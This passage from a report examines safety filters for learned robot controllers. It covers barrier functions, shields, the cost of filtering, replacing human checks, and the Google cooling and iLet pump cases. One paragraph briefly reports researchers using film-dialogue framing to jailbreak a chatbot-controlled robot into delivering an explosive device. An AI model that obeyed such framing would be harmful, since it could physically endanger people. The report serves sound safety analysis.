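Teams can combine these designs. The Simplex system in the instructor's-car paper uses reachability to decide when to switch. It calculates everywhere the car could go, and switches if that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

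### The barrier condition, worked for a cart

Let *x* be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

safe set: all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0

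condition on every command: rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

The positive number α sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin, *h*. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, so it must not fall.

For the cart, *h* is the distance to the wall minus the required gap of 0.2 m. At 1.0 m from the wall, *h* is 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the cart adopts any commanded speed *v* at once. The margin then shrinks at the rate *v*, so with α = 1 per second the condition becomes

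−*v* ≥ −1 × 0.8, so *v* ≤ 0.8 m/s

If the policy commands 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.8 m/s. A command of 0.5 m/s goes through unchanged. As the cart gets closer, the permitted speed falls with the margin, and the cart never quite reaches the 0.2 m limit. With α = 2, the permitted speed would start at 1.6 m/s, so the filter would initially let the 1.5 m/s command through and then have to slow the cart more sharply.

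Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too high. The filter does the same calculation with the wrong distance and initially permits 1.1 m/s. The table shows what happens if the policy keeps commanding 1.5 m/s.

| Time | Accurate sensor: true distance | Accurate sensor: permitted speed | Faulty sensor: true distance | Faulty sensor: displayed distance | Faulty sensor: permitted speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
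| 0 s | 1.00 m | 0.80 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.30 m | 1.10 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.49 m | 0.29 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | 0.40 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.31 m | 0.11 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.35 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 2.4 s | 0.27 m | 0.07 m/s | 0 m (contact) | 0.30 m | 0.10 m/s |

With the faulty sensor, the cart touches the wall at 0.1 m/s. It would stop only at a displayed distance of 0.2 m, which is 10 cm behind the wall's surface. The filter's log shows no violation because every command met the condition as the filter calculated it.

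### When the filter has the wrong position

Cosner and colleagues produced this failure on a modified Segway. The Segway had to stay within 2 metres of a reference point while driving forward at 1 m/s, and it estimated its position with a camera. When the filter made no allowance for errors, the estimated position stayed inside the safe set, but the true position left it after 6.7 seconds.

To fix this, they make the condition stricter by an amount that depends on the largest possible error. For the Segway, they took 0.4 m as the largest error, after comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements. With the stricter condition, both the estimated and the true position stayed inside the safe set.

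Such an allowance can make a machine less useful. If the cart's team subtracted 0.3 m from every reading, the cart would stop 0.2 m from the wall when the sensor read 0.3 m too high. But it would stop at 0.5 m when the sensor was accurate and at 0.8 m when the sensor read 0.3 m too low, which is too far away to deliver anything to a shelf by the wall.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, try to avoid an unnecessarily large allowance for estimation error by training a small network to choose its size. The network first learns to copy a worst-case calculation. Further training in simulation then shrinks the allowance where the robot has room to spare.

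The researchers tested the new filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had walked. In earlier runs the robot had underestimated this distance by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. A standard barrier filter kept the robot clear of the obstacles in seven of ten trials, and the new filter did so in all ten.

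Ten trials are weak evidence, because if the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one about 10% of the time. The simulations give stronger evidence. Over 1,000 flights of a simulated drone at the higher of two reported error levels, the standard filter allowed collisions in 17.7% and the new one in none, while the average time to the goal rose only from 4.50 to 4.56 seconds. However, the researchers set the filter's limit on the size of the error themselves, choosing it to cover the errors they had measured or added. They also acknowledge that the learned allowance has no formal guarantee.

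A position can also be correct when the filter reads it but wrong by the time the command takes effect. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) studied this delay for commands such as restarting a conveyor in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the check used a copy of the plant's state, an operator could press pause after the check and the command would still go ahead. This happened with pauses made from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that maintained that state prevented it. The study used software controllers and does not certify physical safety, but its finding about where to put the check applies to filters too. At 0.8 m/s the cart travels 8 cm in 100 milliseconds, so its filter should run close to the motors and use fresh readings.

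### When the model is wrong

Even with an exact measurement of the machine's position, the filter needs a model to predict what each command will do. Fisac and colleagues tested their reachability filter on small drones that were learning to follow a path up and down a room without touching the floor or ceiling. Their model used only altitude and vertical speed, plus an unknown acceleration to represent everything it left out.

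The assumed range of that unknown determines how early the filter steps in. In an invented example, the model predicts that full thrust slows a falling drone by 5 m/s², but the unknown could reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s². The filter therefore uses 3.5 m/s², at which a drone falling at 2 m/s needs 0.57 m to stop. If a strong downdraught reduces the deceleration by 4 m/s² instead, the drone needs 2 m, and a filter that steps in 0.57 m above the ground will not prevent a crash.

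In the first experiment, the drone never crashed, although it started in mid-air with an untrained policy and immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe region the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. The filter and the learner then alternated control for a while. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to make the drone climb, and by 60 seconds the drone was roughly following a path between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor.

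In the second experiment, the drone revised its own safe region. After ten seconds of flight, it recalculated the range of the unknown from very few measurements, and the new safe region was too large. The accelerations it then measured kept coming close to the edge of the assumed range, so the filter kept the drone away from the floor until a new calculation, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a better estimate.

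This response depends on a second test, which runs alongside the first and uses the latest measurements to keep estimating the probability that the unknown lies within its assumed range. The learner may act only if the drone is inside the safe region and this probability is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise the filter applies its safe action, which moves the drone towards states with more margin, at least if the model is still right about the immediate surroundings. The learner regains control when confidence in the model returns.

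In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. Without the second test, the drone repeatedly struck the ground, even though the ordinary reachability filter was working. With the test, the system quickly detected that the drone was not moving as the model predicted and kept the drone out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

The fan experiment is good evidence that a filter can respond to an error in its own model. But the researchers angled the fan so that its effect grew as the drone descended, which gave the system some warning while it still had room to climb. A snapped propeller would give much less warning. The drone also got its position from a laboratory motion-capture system, so the experiment did not test a wrong model together with a wrong position estimate. The faster test the drone used in flight gives only a local guarantee,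 and the paper reports individual flights but no failure rate.

Shields have the same weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* says the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers seldom know a machine's behaviour as exactly as most shields assume. Its shield works with ranges of probabilities. If a cart's wheels might slip on 1% to 5% of steps, the shield must keep the cart safe at the worst value in that range. The paper proves that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this worst case and no others.

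Sampling the machine's behaviour can provide the probability ranges, with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee then depends on whether the true probabilities lie within those ranges, and samples taken on a dry floor provide little information about how the machine will behave on a wet floor.

### When no safe command is left

The earlier calculation assumed the cart could change speed instantly. With real brakes that slow it by at most 1 m/s every second, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s can't stop in time if it is 1.0 m from the wall. The filter can still command 0.8 m/s, but even under full braking the cart hits the wall at 0.5 m/s. The function *h* has to include the cart's speed as well as its distance from the wall, so that the filter acts before the cart gets into this state.

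A barrier filter's optimisation can have no solution when its safety requirements conflict with the motors' limits. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests to check in advance whether a permitted command will always exist. The tests apply to machines with linear equations and certain simple safety rules. Robot arms and legged robots generally have nonlinear equations, so their designers need another method.

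One such method keeps a backup controller ready. The Segway's filter predicts what would happen if the backup took over, and permits a command only if the backup could still bring the machine into a small region known to be safe. Cosner and colleagues gave the backup one second to reach this region, where it could then keep the Segway balanced. This method makes the safe region smaller than it could be, but the filter always has a command to fall back on.

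The escape has to suit the machine. Auto GCAS ends in a climb because an aircraft has to keep flying, and a drone's escape needs enough battery charge for a landing. Even a good escape can fail if a person steps into the robot's path too late for braking to help, or if somebody pushes it.

*FAITH* (2026) uses a filter that estimates how much harm each action would lead to. If the filter finds no safe action, it shifts the robot's action towards the one with the lowest predicted peak harm. The researchers tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, using boxes to mark the area it had to avoid. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. The hardware results are demonstrations without safety or harm statistics, and the filter is itself learned and has no formal guarantee. Someone must also decide how to compare harms, such as a humanoid falling on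 its own arm versus stepping on a person's foot.

### What filtering costs a working policy

A study of filters has to report completed tasks as well as violations, because an arm that never moves is perfectly safe. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a Franka arm working close to people in three tasks. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones, and it had to be at a complete stop whenever contact was possible. In the handover task, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth, though the measured trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The handover and feeding tasks permitted contact if the energy of the impact stayed below a limit. For the fork, this limit was 0.001 joules, the energy of a 1 kg object moving at about 4.5 cm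 per second.

The filter only slows or stops the robot arm along the path the policy has chosen. Before each short movement, it calculates where the arm and the person could be and checks whether the arm could still stop in time. If the check fails, the arm follows the last stopping movement that passed.

| Task and policy | Completed without / with the filter | Time in an unsafe state without / with the filter |
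| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% / 80% | 67% / 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% / 97% | 32% / 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% / 80% | 41% / 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% / 63% | 85% / 0% |

A diffusion policy produces movements by gradually refining random noise. With 30 runs per condition, the number of completed tasks differed by at most one, so the filter barely reduced performance here. A state counted as unsafe if the arm could have reached the person with more energy than the rule allowed, whether or not it hit them. Römer and colleagues define this by the same kind of prediction that the filter uses, so the 0% result does not independently test the assumed limits on how fast a person can move or how wrong the sensors can be.

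A barrier filter did much worse on the sorting task, completing only 43% of the runs. It pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, and often into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, where the policy struggled to recover. A filter can therefore put a learned policy in the situations where it is least reliable. Braking along the path avoids this, partly because Römer and colleagues gave their policy pictures and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down did not put it in an unfamiliar situation.

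Their simulations show that a team also needs to find out what causes a loss of performance. Average success on three tasks was 91% with an ordinary controller, 4% with a barrier filter and about 70% with the braking filter. Success was also 70% when the researchers turned off the braking but kept the filter's method of translating commands into joint movements, so the translation caused nearly all of that filter's loss.

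Other policies and filters give less complete protection. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, while task success hardly changed, from 63% to 61%. The share with a recorded contact between the robot and a hazard fell from 54% to 13%, and the share that were both successful and safe rose from 29% to 50%. This is a large improvement, but a machine that touches a hazard in one episode out of eight still needs a fence or a much lower speed if the hazard could be a person.

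Some cautious filters leave the machine stuck. In Rober and colleagues' simulations, filters that required a single command to be safe for every possible position had difficulty choosing which side of an obstacle to pass. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points and endless loops in filtered machines. For example, if a pillar stands directly between a cart and its goal, the closest permitted command may be to stop, and the cart would wait there indefinitely. Braking along a fixed path has the same limitation, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary obstacles to future work. A practical remedy is a time limit, after which the machine plans another route or calls a person.

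### Learning behind a filter

If the filter is active during training, some of the policy's commands never take effect while it learns, which can help. In all the scenarios tested in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, learners with a shield performed at least as well as those without, and most learned better. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), learners with a filter scored as high as or higher than the comparison methods in two simulated tasks, with no safety violations when the filter was valid. A less accurate, learned filter allowed some violations, though far fewer than the comparison methods.

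In their first flight, Fisac and colleagues saw that learning slowed while the filter kept overriding the drone, because the measurements then gave little information about what the learner's own commands would have done.

The bigger concern is that the policy may come to rely on the filter. Suppose the warehouse cart gets a reward for reaching the wall quickly. Its policy can command 1.5 m/s all the way and let the filter slow the cart down. The cart will arrive just as soon as one whose policy brakes by itself, so the reward doesn't favour learning to brake. If somebody then turns the filter off, or installs the policy on a cart without one, the cart hits the wall at full speed.

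*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats some of this dependence as part of the design. Its robots train with a filter and keep the same filter in service, which the paper calls critical to its method. Because training includes the consequences of each override, the policy learns to avoid unnecessary ones. This works when overrides get in the way of the task. On the cart they don't, but a small penalty for each override would push its policy towards braking by itself. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the learned controller after one of its commands has made the system switch to the backup.

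Reliance on the filter also raises the risk while the filter is on. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the policy issues one dangerous command an hour, one gets through every 1,000 hours on average. If the policy comes to rely on the filter and issues 100 an hour, the same filter lets one through every ten hours.

A team can measure how much of the machine's safety depends on the filter alone by running the policy in a simulator with the filter off and counting the violations. The result belongs in the signed release record. A changed filter has to go back through the release gate, as a retrained policy does.

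In service, the machine should log every command the filter overrides. If the filter changed 2% of the cart's commands during testing and changes 6% three months later, the floor, the load, a sensor or the policy may have changed. The log can't show which, so someone has to compare it with independent measurements, such as those from a bumper switch or a tape measure.

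## Deciding which human checks the limits can replace

A cart with a well-tested filter no longer needs a person ready to stop it before it hits a wall, but somebody may still have to notice that it is delivering the wrong boxes. The filter protects action safety, which concerns the movement itself, such as whether the machine hits something, squeezes too hard or leaves its permitted area. Delivering the wrong boxes is a failure of decision safety, which concerns whether the act was right in its context.

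Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) quotes the robotics researcher George Pappas's example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm can make the same smooth movement both times, so a limit on speed or force would allow both. In another case, researchers presented instructions as film dialogue and so persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. The robot could have made that delivery without bumping into anything.

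Limits suit action safety because machines can usually measure distance, speed and force. Decision safety often depends on facts that sensors can't measure, such as what a person wants or has agreed to. But a new sensor can allow limits to cover some of these decisions. For example, once a packing arm has a barcode reader, a simple program can enforce the rule "send each jar to the right customer".

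### Four questions for each check

One person often guards against several harms, so the team first lists what each human check is there to prevent. An operator beside the jar-packing arm might be there to stop it crushing glass, hitting a colleague's hand and packing the wrong product. For each harm, the team asks:

1. Can we write the harm as a rule over things the machine measures reliably? A cap of 25 newtons on the grip qualifies if the force sensor is sound. "Pack what the customer wanted" does not.
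2. Is there a safe fallback when the limit acts? The arm can hold still or set the jar down. A drone needs somewhere to land.
3. Is the worst behaviour inside the limits tolerable? The team should imagine a policy that does the most harmful permitted thing all day, even if the policy it tested behaved well.
4. Who notices if the limits are wrong? This has to be a person or an instrument that does not rely on the measurement the limit uses.

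If all four answers are satisfactory, the limit can replace that check. If there is no rule, the person keeps checking or the team adds a sensor. If there is no fallback, the team should probably narrow the operating domain, because a person with two seconds to react is a poor substitute for one. If the worst permitted behaviour is intolerable, the limit must be tighter. If nobody would notice that the limit was wrong, the team needs an independent measurement before it withdraws the person.

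The table applies this to the jar-packing arm.

| Human check | Rule | Fallback | Worst behaviour inside the limits | Who notices a wrong limit | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator watches for a hard grip on glass | Grip force of at most 25 newtons | Hold the jar still | The arm drops some heavy plastic jars | A packer who inspects one package in 200 | The limit replaces the operator |
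| Operator watches for hands near the arm | Arm stops when a hand breaks a light curtain | Stop and hold | The arm moves fast, but only when nobody can reach it | A technician who tests the curtain with a dummy hand each week | The limit replaces the operator |
| Operator checks that the right jar goes into each order | None without a barcode reader | Set the package aside | Every order is wrong | Customers, days later | Keep the operator or fit a reader |
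| Operator decides what to do with an unfamiliar object | Set aside anything outside the known sizes and weights | Set it aside | The arm packs a stray object that resembles a jar in size and weight | The packer who inspects packages | The arm sets objects aside, and a person sorts them once a day |
| Engineer approves each new policy | None, because somebody has to judge which failures are tolerable | Keep the old version | Unknown | Nobody, until the new version is in service | Keep the engineer |

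For unfamiliar objects, the limit lets a person check later instead of standing beside the arm, because the objects can wait in a bin until the afternoon. This often costs less than constant watching or no checking at all.

Before the limit replaces the operator, both should be in place for a while. The team records every time the operator steps in and whether the limit would have acted too. To be 95% confident that the limit misses fewer than one in 100 of the faults the operator catches, the team needs to see it catch 299 in a row. With two such faults a day, that takes five months. The team can shorten the wait by staging faults, but it can only stage faults that somebody has already thought of.

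The most useful records from this period are those of interventions that fit no row in the table. An operator assigned to watch for crushed glass may also smell a hot motor. Those catches are lost when the operator is removed, so the team should check how many there were and how serious the problems could have been. It should also write down what would bring the operator back, such as a new gripper, the filter overriding more commands, or any injury.

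### Ten wrong actions a day

Suppose a policy attempts 10 wrong actions a day. A person who catches 80% of them lets 2 through. A filter has rules for only 6 of them and stops 95% of those, so it lets through 0.3 of the 6 plus the other 4, or 4.3 in total. If both are in place and the person still catches 80% of what gets past the filter, 0.86 get through.

But if the person starts to rely on the filter and catches only 50%, 2.15 get through, slightly more than with the person alone. The filter helps only if the person still catches more than about 53.5% of what reaches them. The cockpit experiment on complacency showed that they could quite possibly fall below that level.

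| Arrangement | Of the 6 that a rule describes | Of the other 4 | Total let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone, catching 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Filter alone | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Both, person catching 80% | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Both, person catching 50% | 0.15 | 2 | 2.15 |
| Both, person checking only the other 4 and catching 90% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The filter lets through more wrong actions in total than the person does, but fewer of those in the first column. If the 6 actions in that column could injure somebody and the other 4 could only spoil a package, the filter alone lets through 0.3 dangerous actions a day and the person alone lets through 1.2. In that case, the filter should take over the check for injuries, and the person should check packages. The last row assumes that the person, with less to watch, catches 90% of the remaining wrong actions. Under that assumption,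 splitting the checks lets through fewer wrong actions than having the person check everything.

These figures assume that the person is equally good at catching both kinds of action. If they instead catch 90% of the 6 that a rule describes and 65% of the rest, they still catch 80% overall, but the combination lets through 1.43 a day instead of 0.86, because the person is worse at catching the actions that the filter doesn't cover.

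The case for replacing people is strong where a limit works. People react too slowly for sudden impacts, and their attention fades. They are also expensive, because a machine that runs around the clock needs 168 hours of watching a week, more than four full-time jobs. The case against replacing them rests on the 4 actions that nobody described. A team can't look up how many such actions there are, and it learns of them mainly when somebody sees them. Once that person leaves, the actions continue unreported, and the filter's record may look better than before.

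Penn Engineering reports that the researchers want several layers of protection: explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that include safety information. These layers can reduce the number of actions that the limits don't describe, but they help less if they share sensors or training data.

### When a learner can stop asking

A machine could ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations and need less help as it learns, so a team can keep a person involved without having them check everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine mathematically when this can be safe. Their results are about learners in general, and their examples include robotic vehicles.

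At each step, the learner sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Each action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Over *T* steps,

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

regret = the mentor's chance − the learner's chance

The product makes this a strict standard. A learner that runs a risk of one in 10,000 at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a disaster. The learner never sees μ, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

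To learn about a situation without trying anything dangerous, the learner needs some connection between one situation and another. The paper assumes what it calls local generalisation. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for any other situation *x*′

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × the distance between *x* and *x*′

If the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a fixed number *L* times the distance between the two situations.

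Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that for any learner whose share of questions shrinks towards zero, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In those environments, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor always acts safely.

The proof divides the possible situations into small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner choose in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. If the learner asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, it has to guess in the other 9,000 and takes the wrong action in about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 77,000.

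The learner fails because the mentor's actions follow no pattern from one section to the next. A second theorem shows that questions can become rare if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that is not too flexible. If the family's Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is finite, the result holds even when an opponent chooses every situation. If only its VC dimension, another standard measure, is finite, the situations must be random enough not to concentrate on a few troublesome points.

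The learner in this proof gives each candidate rule a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of rules that don't match the answer. In each new situation it picks a rule at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely to be picked. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose the action this rule now gives. If that situation is too different from the new one, it asks the mentor again. The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the comparison with earlier situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

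This learner only has to avoid catastrophe, which a car could do by staying parked. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also do useful work, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nothing is reset. Under similar assumptions, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its questions again become rare.

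However, questions can take a very long time to become rare. In both papers, the upper bound on the number of questions depends on *n*, the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. The 2024 bound grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), and the 2025 bound as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table shows what these powers alone give for a million steps. It leaves out the other factors in the bounds, so the figures show how fast the need for help falls but do not predict the number of questions.

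| Quantities that describe a situation | 2024 bound, share of steps | 2025 bound, share of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 50 | 93% | 87% |

With 50 quantities, the share in the better bound falls to half only after about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A learner may do better than its guarantee, especially if only a few of the quantities matter. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting from a set of recordings would greatly reduce the number of questions.

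The assumptions leave out several problems that a machine would face. They require the learner to measure perfectly how similar two situations are and to see everything relevant. A faulty sensor breaks the second requirement, because it can make a new situation look familiar. The assumptions also require the mentor to answer at once, but a car on a road keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

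The guarantee also compares the learner with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor's judgement. A learner that exactly copied the remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. At each step the learner either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while following the policy can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner abstains whenever a situation is too far from familiar ones. In closer situations, it tries the policy and stops using it wherever the results are clearly harmful. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no learner can be guaranteed to do well.

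This design assumes that doing nothing is always safe, so it depends on the fallback from the list of four questions. That assumption is usually true for a cart in a warehouse corridor but not for a drone. The learner also finds out what is harmful by causing some harm, so the team has to be sure that mistakes near familiar situations are tolerable.

### A learner that asks too late

The wrong lesson itself may stop a machine from noticing that it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The program had learned to run right and ignored the coin. A second program, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor.

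The researchers first let the program ask for help whenever it was unsure what to do. This raised its score over 1,000 test levels, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A program that asked at random moments did significantly better, probably because it got some help early in the level. Adding a detector for unusual pictures only raised the results to about the level of asking at random.

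To find out why, they trained two helpers on the test levels themselves. One received the picture and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the program's internal description of the picture and requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The difference is probably because the internal description did not include the coin.

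A jar-packing policy that follows the tray could have the same defect if it never learned to represent the jar's material. The experiment used one game and one training method, and the mentor was another program, so the percentages do not apply to robots. But asking for help at random is easy to try, and a team should require any system that asks for help to outperform random asking. The team should also send a random sample of routine actions to a person, including ones to which the machine assigned high confidence.

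### Google's data-centre cooling

At Google's data centres, people stopped approving each action of a learned system that manages cooling. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that machine learning had cut the cooling bill by 40%. At that stage the system only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

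Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a system that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and, from the rest, chooses the one that should save the most energy within its safety constraints. The move to direct control came partly from the operators, who had said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

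The case does well on the four questions. The main harm is overheating, which a team can express as limits on temperatures and other readings. If the AI breaks a constraint or an operator switches the AI off, the ordinary rule-based controller takes over smoothly. Google also made the permitted range narrower than it might have been, so the worst behaviour inside it should mostly waste energy. The AI's choice has to satisfy constraints the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks it against its own constraints. Operators supervise the plant and can override the AI at any time.

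So people stopped approving each action, but they still set the limits and watch the results. It is less clear who would notice a wrong limit. If a thermometer reads too low, both layers of checks could accept a bad action, unless one layer uses another sensor or an operator notices that the reading is wrong.

Gamble and Gao acknowledge that keeping the AI within a narrow range gives up some savings for safety, and Google planned to widen the range later. Under direct control, cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than the historical baseline, and about 30% better after nine months, as the training data grew. (These figures may not be comparable with the earlier 40%, since the accounts use different measures.) The AI also surprised operators by using winter weather to make the water colder than normal. A person who approved each action might have rejected that idea and lost the saving.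 But it would also be useful to have a person check surprising actions, in case the next one is harmful.

The post says the system was operating safely and dependably, but it comes from the companies that built the system and gives no count of broken constraints, overrides or switches to the backup. It is therefore better evidence for the design than for any particular level of safety.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project and gives more detail about the limits. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran live trials on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days. The learned controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and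 13% at the other.

Their controller has two kinds of limit. Limits on its own commands, such as the lowest water temperature it may request, are certain to hold because it considers only permitted commands. Limits on future sensor readings depend on a prediction. The controller examines 100,000 possible commands at each step and keeps those for which

predicted reading + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

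where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the water must not exceed 8 °C, the average prediction for one command is 7.6 °C, and the networks disagree by 0.3 °C. With α = 1 the sum is 7.9 °C and the command is allowed. With α = 2 it is 8.2 °C and the controller discards it. But the networks all learn from the same data, so they can agree and still be wrong.

Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits. The limits hold if the prediction model is correct, and the team made manual adjustments where necessary. This was acceptable because a small amount of violation was tolerable and the building's own control system also checked each command. Such limits would fail on the question about worst behaviour in a plant where one brief violation could kill somebody.

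The controller also retrained every day on all the data collected. Nobody could run full release checks on a new policy every morning, so the safety argument has to rest on the limits, the building's own checks and the people who watch the plant. The people who designed the limits therefore did part of the work that testers would otherwise do for each version.

Recent reviews are cautious about how widely this evidence applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two buildings as live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, though it notes that the learned controller met the comfort constraints about as often as the ordinary one. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source to establish it. Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to Google's, which is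 some evidence that Google's is reinforcement learning too. The distinction makes little difference to the human checks, since both systems rely on learned predictions. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

### An insulin pump that sets its own doses

The iLet, an insulin pump made by the American company Beta Bionics, works out doses itself for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin reports the glucose level every five minutes. At the start the wearer enters only their body weight, and the pump then adapts its dosing to how their glucose responds. This is online learning, although it is closer to adaptive control than to a large neural network. The FDA cleared the pump in May 2023 for people aged six and over.

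With most earlier pumps, the wearer and a doctor set the background dose, the dose for each gram of carbohydrate, and the correction for high glucose. The iLet sets these itself. The wearer no longer counts carbohydrates, but still tells the pump about meals and whether each is their usual size, smaller or larger. They also choose among a few glucose targets, replace the parts that wear out, and eat sugar if their glucose falls too low.

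The pump does less well than a cooling plant on the four questions. Low glucose is a measurable harm, but the sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose and can be wrong. Pausing the insulin helps when glucose is falling, but several hours without any can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Its worst behaviour within the limits could therefore still cause serious harm, so the wearer needs alarms and a separate finger-prick test to detect sensor or dosing errors.

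In 2022 the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published a randomised trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For 13 weeks, 219 people used the iLet with insulin and 107 continued their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. The share of time with very low glucose did not differ significantly between the groups.

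Severe low-glucose events, in which the person needs someone else's help, occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. This amounts to roughly ten events with the iLet and three with usual treatment over 13 weeks. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. The results support letting the pump replace the routine dose settings for people like those in the trial, but provide little evidence about whether the wearer could safely stop supervising it.

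Meal announcements show why some of that supervision has to stay. If the wearer announces dinner and is then called away from the table, the pump has already delivered insulin for food they will not eat. The dose was within its limits and the glucose reading was accurate, but only the wearer knows that the meal was skipped.
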